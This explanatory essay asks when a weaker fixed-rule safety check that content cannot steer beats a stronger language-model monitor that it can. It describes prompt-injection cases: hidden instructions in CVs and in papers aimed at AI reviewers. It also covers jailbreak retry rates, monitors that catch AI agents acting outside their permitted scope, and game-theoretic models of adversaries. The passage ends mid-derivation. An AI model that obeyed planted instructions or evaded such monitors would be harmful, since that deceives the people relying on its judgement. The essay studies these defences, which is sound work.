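# When a weaker safety check that cannot be manipulated is better than a stronger one that can

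## How the content under inspection can change a safety check's verdict

A safety check examines something, such as a program, a contract or an AI agent's next proposed action, and either allows or blocks it. Some checks are fixed rules, which people write out in full without using training data. Examples are a pattern match, a list of permitted destinations and a test of whether a user holds the right permission. Other checks are model-based monitors, whose verdict comes from a trained model, anything from a small classifier to a large language model. Language models usually judge better than fixed rules because they respond to meaning and context that no pattern captures, but the text they judge can contain words that change their verdict.

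For example, an employer might use a language model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate adds a line of hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. A human reader wouldn't notice the line, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV and may act on it, even though it doesn't make the candidate any better qualified. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and written by David C, its technical director for platforms research.

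Now suppose the employer used a cruder screen that passes a CV only if the candidate's professional licence number appears in the regulator's register. It would turn away some good candidates and pass some poor ones, but the hidden line would have no effect on it. Whether that is a good enough reason to prefer the less accurate check depends on how much better the model is with ordinary CVs, how many candidates write their CVs with the check in mind, and how badly the model does against those who do.

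Some job applicants hide instructions in their CVs to influence AI screening. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, gives two estimates of how common such tricks are. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, estimated that 1% of CVs contained a trick in the first half of 2025. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, detects hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. The two firms may not be counting the same thing, since hidden text includes an older trick of adding invisible keywords. It is less clear whether the tricks work. One graduate told the newspaper of getting one interview from about 60 applications with an ordinary CV, and six from about 30 after adding hidden instructions, but that is one person's experience with no comparison group. Recruiters in Built In's *Your AI Resume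 Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say such tactics do not influence hiring software.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

A check's detection rate is the share of harmful items it catches, and the harmful items it doesn't catch are its misses. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. The counts below are invented and assume a batch of 1,000 items, 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

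| Check | Harmful items blocked (of 100) | Harmless items blocked (of 900) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% |
| Model, low threshold | 90 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| Model, high threshold | 75 | 9 | 75% | 1% |

The model appears twice because a model-based monitor normally produces a score, and its operator chooses the score above which it blocks. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. A check that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the share of harmless items the check blocks.

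In the table, the low-threshold model beats the fixed rule by 30 percentage points, but it also wrongly blocks 81 more harmless items. When both checks have a false-positive rate of 1%, the lead shrinks to 15 points, and only those 15 points come from the model's better judgement. Many fixed rules have no threshold to adjust, so the practical approach is to measure the rule's false-positive rate and adjust the model's threshold to match it.

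Small differences in the false-positive rate matter more than they seem to, because harmful items rarely make up as much as a tenth of a real stream. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a check with a 1% false-positive rate blocks about ten harmless items for every harmful one that arrives.

Both rates also depend on what the author of each test item knew about the check. An attack is tailored if it was made with knowledge of the check it has to pass, and untailored if its author knew nothing about the check. Most published accuracy figures come from untailored items, so they don't show how well a model catches tailored attacks. A model that catches 75% of untailored attacks may catch far fewer tailored ones, or nearly as many. Which check catches more also depends on the proportion of attacks that are tailored. The next section calculates the break-even share, the proportion above which the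 fixed rule catches more than the model.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats. In the recruitment example, the employer's instruction and the candidate's CV are in the same sequence, and the verdict is the next few tokens the model adds. Every earlier token can influence the verdict, including those in the CV, and nothing in this process ensures that the model treats only the employer's words as instructions.

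When a language model treats text in the material it is processing as an instruction, that text is usually called a prompt injection. Steering is broader, and covers any content that someone shows a check to influence its judgement and change its verdict, while leaving the harmful thing the same. One way to steer a check is to order it to approve the item, but a misleading description of the item's purpose might also work.

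For its 2026 conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned some reviewers to a policy that forbade any use of language models. To catch violations, the organisers placed hidden text in every submitted paper, instructing any model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that in trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models tested complied more than 80% of the time. Getting a model to add a harmless phrase is probably easier than getting it to reverse a judgement, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how often hidden text would get a bad paper accepted. But the trials do show that text the user neither wrote nor saw regularly changes what a model produces.

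SQL injection is a similar problem in programming. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an injection attack, someone enters text in a web form, a carelessly written program pastes that text into a query, and the database executes part of it as a command. The attack is almost 30 years old and, by David C's account, peaked around 2010; websites rarely suffer from it now. The proper fix is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a query with a gap in it, and the database determines the command before the user's text fills the gap. The database then treats that text only as a value to store or compare with other values, and does not execute it, whatever it contains.

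Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database treats commands and values differently. A language model has no stage at which it fixes the command before processing the data. Developers have tried to add this distinction by training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, marking outside material as data, and running detectors on inputs. These measures can make an attack less likely to succeed. In David C's view, they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and it is very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

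David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, which is security engineers' term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers should assume that it will sometimes be confused and limit the damage. One rule of thumb, which David C takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A model that handles email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger could not safely use. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

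David C is writing mainly about systems that call tools and other software, and the advice is harder to apply to safety checks. A screening model's only privilege is the power to pass a CV, which is what the candidate wants to exploit. Removing that power would remove the check. The employer can instead reduce the number of cases in which the model's verdict is final.

The shared sequence of tokens explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will resist steering, but not how often steering will succeed. A model that gives way to one steering attempt in a thousand could still be a far better check than a crude rule that anyone can evade by changing a word. A defender can only find out which check is better by measuring how often each one fails.

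### Not learned, deterministic, unsteerable, hard to evade

Designers, David C advises, should put more weight on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that constrain what a system can do. The phrase runs together two properties, and people who recommend fixed rules often have two more in mind as well:

- *Not learned*: people wrote the decision procedure, and no training data shaped it.
- *Deterministic*: the same input always gets the same verdict.
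- *Unsteerable*: content added to an item cannot talk the check into passing it.
- *Hard to evade*: changing the harmful thing, or its form, does not easily stop the check from recognising it.

A candidate who steers the screen adds a line addressed to the model and leaves the work history unchanged, while one who evades it rewrites the work history until the screen no longer detects the gap. Evasion tends to take more effort because the altered content must still serve its purpose, whereas adding a line takes almost no effort.

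A few checks show how far apart the four properties can lie.

| Check | Not learned | Deterministic | Unsteerable | Hard to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model set to give the same answer every time | No | Yes | No | Varies |
| Denylist of phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CV screen that counts keywords | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier that receives only numbers and menu choices | No | Yes | Yes, by free text | Depends on the fields |
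| Random selection for human inspection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowlist of destinations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Determinism turns out to have little to do with steering. An operator can set up a language model so that identical input produces identical output, but the hidden line in the CV is part of the input, and the model will now approve that CV every single time. This even helps the attacker a little, because a text that has worked once will keep working. Random selection is the opposite case. If an employer draws one CV in ten for a careful human reading, nobody can predict the draw, and nothing a candidate writes will change the odds. (Microsoft also sorts its defences into deterministic and probabilistic ones; its definitions belong with the email assistants they were written for.)

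A phrase denylist is a fixed rule that blocks a message if and only if it contains a listed phrase. Adding text to the message, however persuasive, won't get it through, because the phrase is still there. But almost anyone can get past the rule by rewording the phrase. David C warns about developers using denylists to filter out known wordings of prompt injection, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

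Fixed rules can also be steered, as keyword counters that screen CVs show. Candidates were adding invisible keywords well before they began hiding instructions. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, told the Washington Post that the trick works, as Fortune (2024) reported, though it might account for only 10% or 15% of the variability between an accepted CV and a rejected one. The counter is untrained and always gives the same answer for the same CV, but candidates can steer it because it counts added words in their favour. A phrase denylist counts words only against the sender, so adding more of them gains nothing. Whether added text can improve the verdict does more to explain a check's resistance to steering than whether the check was learned.

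Learned checks can resist steering too, if free text never reaches them. For example, nobody can write instructions to a fraud classifier whose only inputs are the amount of a payment, the age of the account and a country picked from a menu. People can still misreport these fields or change their behavior to get favorable values, so how easily they evade the classifier depends on how hard the fields are to fake.

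An allowlist permits only what is on it. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to send data to only five named addresses. Something it reads may well persuade it to try a sixth, but the list blocks the attempt whatever the agent's reason and however the address is described. This works because an allowlist blocks by default, whereas a denylist lets through anything its writers didn't foresee. The drawback is that legitimate users can't send data to other acceptable destinations until somebody adds them. The list also doesn't restrict what the agent sends to the five permitted addresses, so it does little to stop an attacker who controls one of them.

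### Hidden instructions to machine reviewers

Attempts to steer reviews are well documented in academic publishing. Journals and conferences send submitted papers to other researchers for review, and some of those researchers use a language model to do the work, with or without permission. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) containing hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

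Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again and found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions, all on the preprint server arXiv. Ten of the instructions asked for a positive review, three for acceptance and two for both. The remaining three specified which strengths the review should praise and which trivial faults it might mention. Many were nearly identical, so Lin suspected that authors were copying them from one another. Lin found none on four other preprint servers or in published papers, but treated 18 as a lower bound because authors could insert an instruction for the review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

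By November 2026 both kinds of case had appeared. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported a hidden instruction in an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, and another in a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found none. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found the SSRN instruction and noticed that the paper's journal version did not contain it, which fits Lin's suspicion about deletion. Taylor & Francis, which publishes the biomechanics journal, retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

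Lin reports no case in which hidden instructions in one of the 18 papers are known to have changed a decision, so the evidence on their effects comes from experiments. Lin cites one by Ye and colleagues in which inserted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own trial, hidden instructions made no difference when the user had explicitly asked the model for a negative or critical review.

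Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin is unconvinced, because a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, and these all favoured the author. ICML took a similar view in a July 2025 statement added to its *Publication Ethics*. The organisers classed such instructions as scientific misconduct even though their reviewers were forbidden to use language models, and compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. They had found hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers. With the conference about a week away, they thought rejection too severe and instead reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board. The 2026 rules are harsher. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, prompt injection is grounds for rejecting everything an author has submitted, whether or not the co-authors knew.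 South Korean guidelines also banned hidden prompts, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that September.

ICML's own hidden phrases were a good example of a weak check with very few false positives. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. They then searched the reviews for the pair, and a person verified every match. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The search flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and led to the rejection of 497 papers whose authors had broken the reviewing policy they had agreed to. The detection rate is unknown. The organisers concede that the method was easy to circumvent, that it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and that it may have caught only the most careless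 reviewers. A reviewer could evade the check by editing the text, but could not change its result by adding an argument to the review.

The NeurIPS conference adopted the same technique later in 2026, and it produced a different kind of false positive. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the organisers' hidden text (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. The organisers say they have told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers.

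An editor can look for hidden instructions. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software recognises in an image of the page. This exposes hidden words however they are phrased, whereas rewording can get them past a denylist. But manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the field, traces a progression from explicit instructions to ordinary-looking changes in presentation, including rewrites that keep a paper's meaning but change the outcome of an AI review. Such a rewrite is hard to classify as either steering or evasion, because the research and its flaws are unchanged and the words that sway the model are the paper's own. The file comparison would not detect it, since every word is visible on the page. An editor could prevent this kind of manipulation entirely only by withholding the prose from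 the model, but the prose is most of what a reviewer has to judge.

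## Calculating when the less accurate check catches more

Suppose a defender has set the model's threshold so that the model and the fixed rule wrongly block the same share of harmless items. If the defender can use only one of them, the better check is the one that catches more attacks. Running both and blocking anything that either one flags is a separate option. Which one catches more attacks depends on four detection rates and one proportion.

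| | Untailored attacks | Tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model catches | m | m′ |
| Fixed rule catches | r | r′ |

Each rate in the right-hand column refers to attacks made with knowledge of that particular check. If a is the share of attacks that are tailored, the model catches (1 − a)m + am′ of all attacks and the rule catches (1 − a)r + ar′. The rule catches more when its gain on tailored attacks exceeds its loss on untailored ones:

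a(r′ − m′) > (1 − a)(m − r)

Solving for a gives the break-even share:

a > (m − r) / ((m − r) + (r′ − m′))

This holds when the model catches more untailored attacks (m > r) and the rule catches more tailored ones (r′ > m′). If the model also catches at least as many tailored attacks, the rule never catches more overall.

As an invented example, suppose a model catches 95% of untailored attacks and 10% of tailored ones, while a rule catches 60% of both. The break-even share of tailored attacks is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.50), or about 0.41. If 20 of every 100 attacks are tailored, the model catches 78 and the rule catches 60. If 60 are tailored, the model catches 44 and the rule still catches 60.

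### Finding the numbers to put in

The share a is a proportion of attacks, whereas the two estimates of hidden text in CVs, 1% and roughly 10%, are proportions of all CVs. If one CV in five should fail the screen, and only those CVs contain hidden text, the estimates correspond to values of a of 5% and 50%, which are on opposite sides of 41%. The share can also rise quickly if people copy attacks from one another, as Lin suspected authors were doing with hidden instructions. A copied attack still counts as tailored, even if the person using it knows nothing about the check.

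The model's rate on tailored attacks, m′, is the hardest number to measure because it depends on how hard the testers tried. Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts in one test don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach. That many failures in a row suggest a success rate below about 0.05%, but only for attacks like the ones in the test. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which deals with harmful requests that people split across a conversation, describes a monitor by its worst-case rates of misses and false alarms, so the paper's safety bounds hold whatever strategy the attacker chooses.

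Comparing checks at different false-positive rates can make a poor rule look good. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving AI agents, a pattern-based rule caught 86% of the bad cases and a language model caught 95.4%. But the rule also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, against 5.6% for the model. Flagging 78% of all cases at random would have caught 78% of the bad ones, so the patterns added only eight percentage points. If 8.1% of cases are bad, as in the test set, about 9% of the rule's alerts are correct, compared with 60% of the model's.

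### Attackers who move to what the rule does not cover

The worked example set r′ equal to r, which assumes that knowing the rule doesn't help an attacker. This assumption is the weakest part of the simple argument for fixed rules. Attackers can't manipulate a fixed rule into passing something it covers, but if they know what it covers, they can reach the same goal in a way it doesn't cover. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction is likely to attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

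Let s be the share of attackers, among those the rule would otherwise catch, who can switch to a route it doesn't cover. Then r′ = r(1 − s). If the other invented figures stay the same, the break-even share changes as follows.

| Share of attackers who can switch (s) | Rule's detection of tailored attacks (r′) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 41% |
| One half | 30% | 64% |
| Two thirds | 20% | 78% |
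| Five sixths or more | 10% or less | The rule never catches more |

In the third row, the rule becomes the better choice only if more than three quarters of all attacks are tailored, even though the model misses nine in ten tailored attacks. So a defender who prefers the rule needs to show that the model is easy to steer, and also needs a reason to think that most attackers have no alternative to tailoring their attacks.

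The best reason to expect a rule to hold up against an attacker is that it tests something the harm cannot happen without. A thief can get around a limit on single payments by making many small ones. A daily limit on the total leaving an account applies however the money is divided, although a thief with access to several accounts can still take the limit from each. An allowlist likewise covers every destination, whereas a phrase denylist's catch rate under attack, r′, may be close to zero.

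A rule that forces attackers onto slower or less profitable routes may reduce the damage without catching anyone. The break-even formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only detections.

### Repeated attempts

All these rates are for a single attempt, and many attackers can try again. If a check catches 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In general, an attack that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies this formula to attempts to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts, and 98% in 400.

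If each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, a model that catches 95% of single attempts has only a 60% chance of stopping ten in a row. For a model that catches 99%, the chance falls to 60% after 51 attempts. A rule that covers 60% of attacks stops that 60% however many times the attacker submits them. If the defender can limit each person to five attempts, the 95% model has a 77% chance of stopping all five, which is better than the rule's 60%.

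Published tests show that the independence assumption overstates how often random retries succeed. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes Anthropic's results for one and 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

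| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

These models were working as assistants, not as monitors, and the tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking. But in every row the measured figure is below the calculated one, and the gap is large where there were many attempts.

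Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this kind of gap. They reanalysed repeated attempts to get several models to answer 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average success rate over all the prompts improved much more slowly. For most models, its negative logarithm fell roughly as ck^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and c and b are constants. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough prompts have a single-attempt success rate very close to zero. Those prompts keep failing long after the easy ones have succeeded. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of prompts. Every prompt succeeded within the budget of attempts, and the model's average success rate rose faster than the others'.

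Suppose 10% of attacks have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other 90% have none. The average success rate on one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts it is 10%, not the 63% it would be if every attack had a 1% chance per attempt. A defender therefore can't predict from the single-attempt rate alone how well the check will withstand repeated attempts.

The formula is not a safe upper limit, though, because it assumes the attacker retries at random. A real attacker may learn from each refusal or focus on the attacks that come closest to working. The measurements also contain errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that an automatic grader with a small false-positive rate will eventually report a success that never happened. If the error rate is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 63%.

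A fixed rule is an extreme case of this unevenness, because each attack against it succeeds either every time or never, and anyone who learns of a gap can use it. If the rule covers 60% of routes and an attacker can move freely between them, there is a 64% chance that at least one of two random choices gets through. The rule therefore has an advantage under repeated attempts only when the attacker cannot change route. A model can also be very resistant in a narrow setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment.

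### Average accuracy and consistent accuracy

A check's accuracy is an average over many verdicts, but an attacker usually needs only one wrong verdict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared average accuracy with consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper then counted a group as passed only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

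A model that gets about 3% of single answers wrong may have a weak point in 14% of the groups. The top five models could solve every group when given four tries at each question, so they had failed at things they were able to do. Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks measure this best-case performance and miss the worst-case performance. The gap between the two ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models.

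Nobody was trying to mislead the models in this test, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matter little to a monitor that reads text. The sample is also biased, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five reference models had got it wrong in four tries. The same arithmetic applies to safety checks, although the percentages don't carry over. It matters more when someone is looking for weak points, because an attacker searches for the model's failures and keeps using them, while an ordinary test chooses items without regard to where the model fails.

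### Unequal costs of misses and false alarms

When both checks have the same false-positive rate, they produce the same number of false alarms, so the cost of a false alarm has no effect on the choice. It matters when the rates differ. Let q be the share of items that are harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The model's extra false alarms then cancel out some of its extra detections, by an amount

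K = (F / M) × ((1 − q) / q) × (model's false-positive rate − rule's false-positive rate)

and the break-even share becomes

a > ((m − r) − K) / ((m − r) + (r′ − m′))

The table uses the original invented detection rates, with 10% of items harmful.

| Relative costs | Model blocks 3% of harmless items, rule 1% | Model 1%, rule 3% |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 10 times a false alarm | 39% | 43% |
| Both cost the same | 20% | 62% |
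| A false alarm costs 10 times a miss | The rule is always better | The rule is never better |

When misses are much more harmful than false alarms, the break-even point moves back towards 41%, because the choice then depends almost entirely on how much each check detects. If false alarms are harmful enough, they can determine the choice on their own, regardless of how common tailored attacks are.

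Which row applies depends on the job. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004, not the later fraud paper with the same title) studied spam filters and set the penalty for losing a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam message through. *ScopeJudge* (2026) deals with the opposite case, a monitor for AI agents that test computer security. A miss there means the agent has acted outside its permitted scope, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for approval. But too many false alarms risk approval fatigue, in which people stop looking carefully at what they approve.

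False alarms matter more when harmful items are rare. If one item in 1,000 is harmful and the model blocks 3% of harmless items while the rule blocks 1%, a miss must be more than 57 times as bad as a false alarm for the model to be better, even against untailored attacks. Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical actions, guards against it by reporting what share of alerts would be correct if 8% of cases were bad.

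These calculations assume the model's threshold is fixed. An operator can adjust it as the costs change, and a comparison at one threshold leaves out this advantage of the model.

Some misses may also do more damage than others, because people who study a check before attacking it may be after something more valuable. If each tailored attack that gets through does five times the damage of an untailored one, and the false-positive rates are equal, the break-even share in the original example falls from 41% to 12%.

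### The adversarial classification game

Dalvi and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of a classifier whose opponents respond to it. Their game has two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier labels each item as malicious or innocent, and gains or loses depending on whether the label is right. It may also incur a cost for each feature it measures. Adversary can change the features of malicious items but not innocent ones, at a cost for each change, and gains when Classifier labels a malicious item innocent. Each player knows the other's costs and payoffs.

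The classifier in the study is naive Bayes, a standard spam filter at the time. It scores each word based on how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is over a threshold. The spammer's best response is to find the least costly set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. A spammer therefore won't alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product.

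Classifier can then respond in turn. When a message looks innocent, it considers every spam message that Adversary would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as well:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that Adversary would change into x′

Here x is the original message and x′ is the one that arrives. If many likely spam messages would end up as x′, Classifier blocks it even though its words look harmless.

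Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They let the spammer add or replace up to 20 words per message, or add up to about 200 characters in a version that counted characters instead of words. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for losing a legitimate email was 10.

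| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter missed | Adversary-aware filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, charged by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter's detection rate fell from 80% to zero when the spammer added words. This is a clear case of steering, since the advertisement itself stayed the same. By the break-even formula, a rule that reliably caught 60% of spam would catch more than that filter once more than a quarter of the spam was tailored this way. The adversary-aware filter recovered all the lost detections and blocked no legitimate mail, so the same rule would never beat it. That filter recovered less when the spammer used synonyms, which is closer to evasion because it changes the advertisement's own wording, but it still caught 66% of the spam, slightly more than the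 rule would.

This is good evidence that a learned check need not be easy to steer, but the adversary-aware filter was tested under unusually favorable conditions. It was given the exact changes the spammer could make, the penalty for each one and the value of a delivered message. The spammer planned its changes against the ordinary filter, without suspecting that a different one was in use. A defender using a language model as a monitor has no comparable list of changes, because an attacker can write anything.

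Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the spammer learning a new model of the filter after each one. When the spammer could only add words, the two sides' strategies never stabilized. Words that looked innocent in one round became common in spam, so the filter began to count them as evidence of spam. The spammer then dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. They proved that a stable pair of strategies always exists in a simplified version, where each possible change either carries a fixed penalty or is impossible, but left open whether one always exists in the general game.

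Strategic classification, a later line of work, studies how much weight to give features that people can change on purpose. Another line of work lets the defender randomise. According to Dritsoula et al. (2017), finding the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims was still an open problem. Most of the related games about where to place limited security resources, however, had a single equilibrium, which required the defender to choose at random.

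## A field experiment with scoring rules that people could game

Dalvi and colleagues gave their spam filter a measure of how hard each change would be for a spammer to make. This difficulty is usually unknown, but it can sometimes be measured. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured it for 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya. They paid participants according to rules that scored their phone use. One rule was a standard statistical prediction, and the other, a manipulation-aware rule, gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake. Telling participants the standard rule raised its error by 23%. After disclosure, the manipulation-aware rule's error was only 9.3% above the standard rule's error before disclosure.

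### A published rule and people who respond to it

The theory behind the second rule starts from a game between two players, Jury and Contestant, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues defined in *Strategic Classification* (2015). Each person x has a correct label h(x), which is +1 if Jury should accept them and −1 otherwise.

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels everyone +1 or −1.
2. Contestant, who knows f, may change x into x′ at a cost c(x, x′).
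3. Jury labels x′. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(x′) equals h(x), the correct label for the original person. Contestant's payoff is f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Moving from −1 to +1 adds 2 to Contestant's payoff. Someone the classifier would reject therefore looks for changes that earn acceptance and subtract less than 2 from their payoff, then makes the one that subtracts the least, or changes nothing if there are none.

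Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can buy more. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and every family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school sets the bar at 140, only families that already have at least 100 books can reach it. Every decision is then correct, although some deserving families have to buy books they don't need. This works only if the school knows what families will spend and they all spend about the same, and no bar would work if books were free.

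Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a near-optimal classifier when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has a price and a change costs the difference, as with the books. They also proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve is also intractable in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

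They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs of gaming were partly wrong. They simulated the spammers' behaviour from a cost model, so this test is weaker evidence than the Nairobi experiment, in which real people decided how to respond.

### Why ignoring a signal can improve decisions

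Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, 50 of them suitable, and can judge them by a written statement and a professional register. If nobody fakes anything, the statement classifies 90% of the suitable applicants and 90% of the unsuitable ones correctly. The register classifies only 70% of each group correctly, but nobody can fake an entry. The job is worth 10 to an applicant, and faking a good statement costs 1. These numbers are invented.

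If applicants couldn't change their statements, the employer should follow the statements whenever the two signals disagree, and would judge 90 applicants correctly. But once applicants know this, everyone with a poor statement will give up 1 to improve it and gain 10. All 100 statements then look good, and the employer judges only 50 applicants correctly. If the employer used the register alone, it would judge 70 correctly.

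Under the register rule, applicants have no reason to fake a statement, so the statements on file are honest again. An analyst who compared them with applicants' later performance would find them 90% accurate and might advise the employer to use them. If the employer did, the next applicants would start faking, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

An extra signal cannot worsen a judge's decisions when the data are fixed, because the judge can always disregard it. When people change the data in response to the rule, the signal still does no harm if the judge can fix its weight in advance and keep to it. Otherwise, it can do harm because people expect the judge to use it. An employer who never collects statements therefore makes a more believable commitment to ignore them than one who collects them and promises not to look.

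*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the Nairobi paper, cites economic results for and against using more indicators. Holmström proved in 1979 that an employer writing a contract should use any informative signal. Niehaus and colleagues found that when the officials in charge are corruptible, extra indicators of poverty can make benefits reach the wrong people, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

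In the example, the employer can do slightly better than ignoring the statement completely by picking one case in ten at random and deciding it by the statement. Applicants would then expect to gain 10 × 0.1 = 1 from faking, which is no more than it costs, so they would have no reason to do it. The employer would get 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 = 72 decisions right. If faking cost only 0.1, the employer could safely use the statement in only one case in 100, and would get 70.2 right. How much a judge can use a signal therefore depends on the cost of faking it relative to what people gain by faking it.

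Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the same problem for decisions on a sliding scale, such as a search ranking or the size of a scholarship. Each person has a true value t, which the judge wants to match, and a gaming ability g. The judge sees a signal x and awards wx plus a constant, so w is the weight on the signal. People inflate their signals in proportion to the weight and to their own ability:

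x = t + kwg

Here k measures how easy the signal is to fake. Suppose t and g are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and the judge sets the constant to cancel the average inflation. The judge's mean squared error is then

(1 − w)² + k²w⁴

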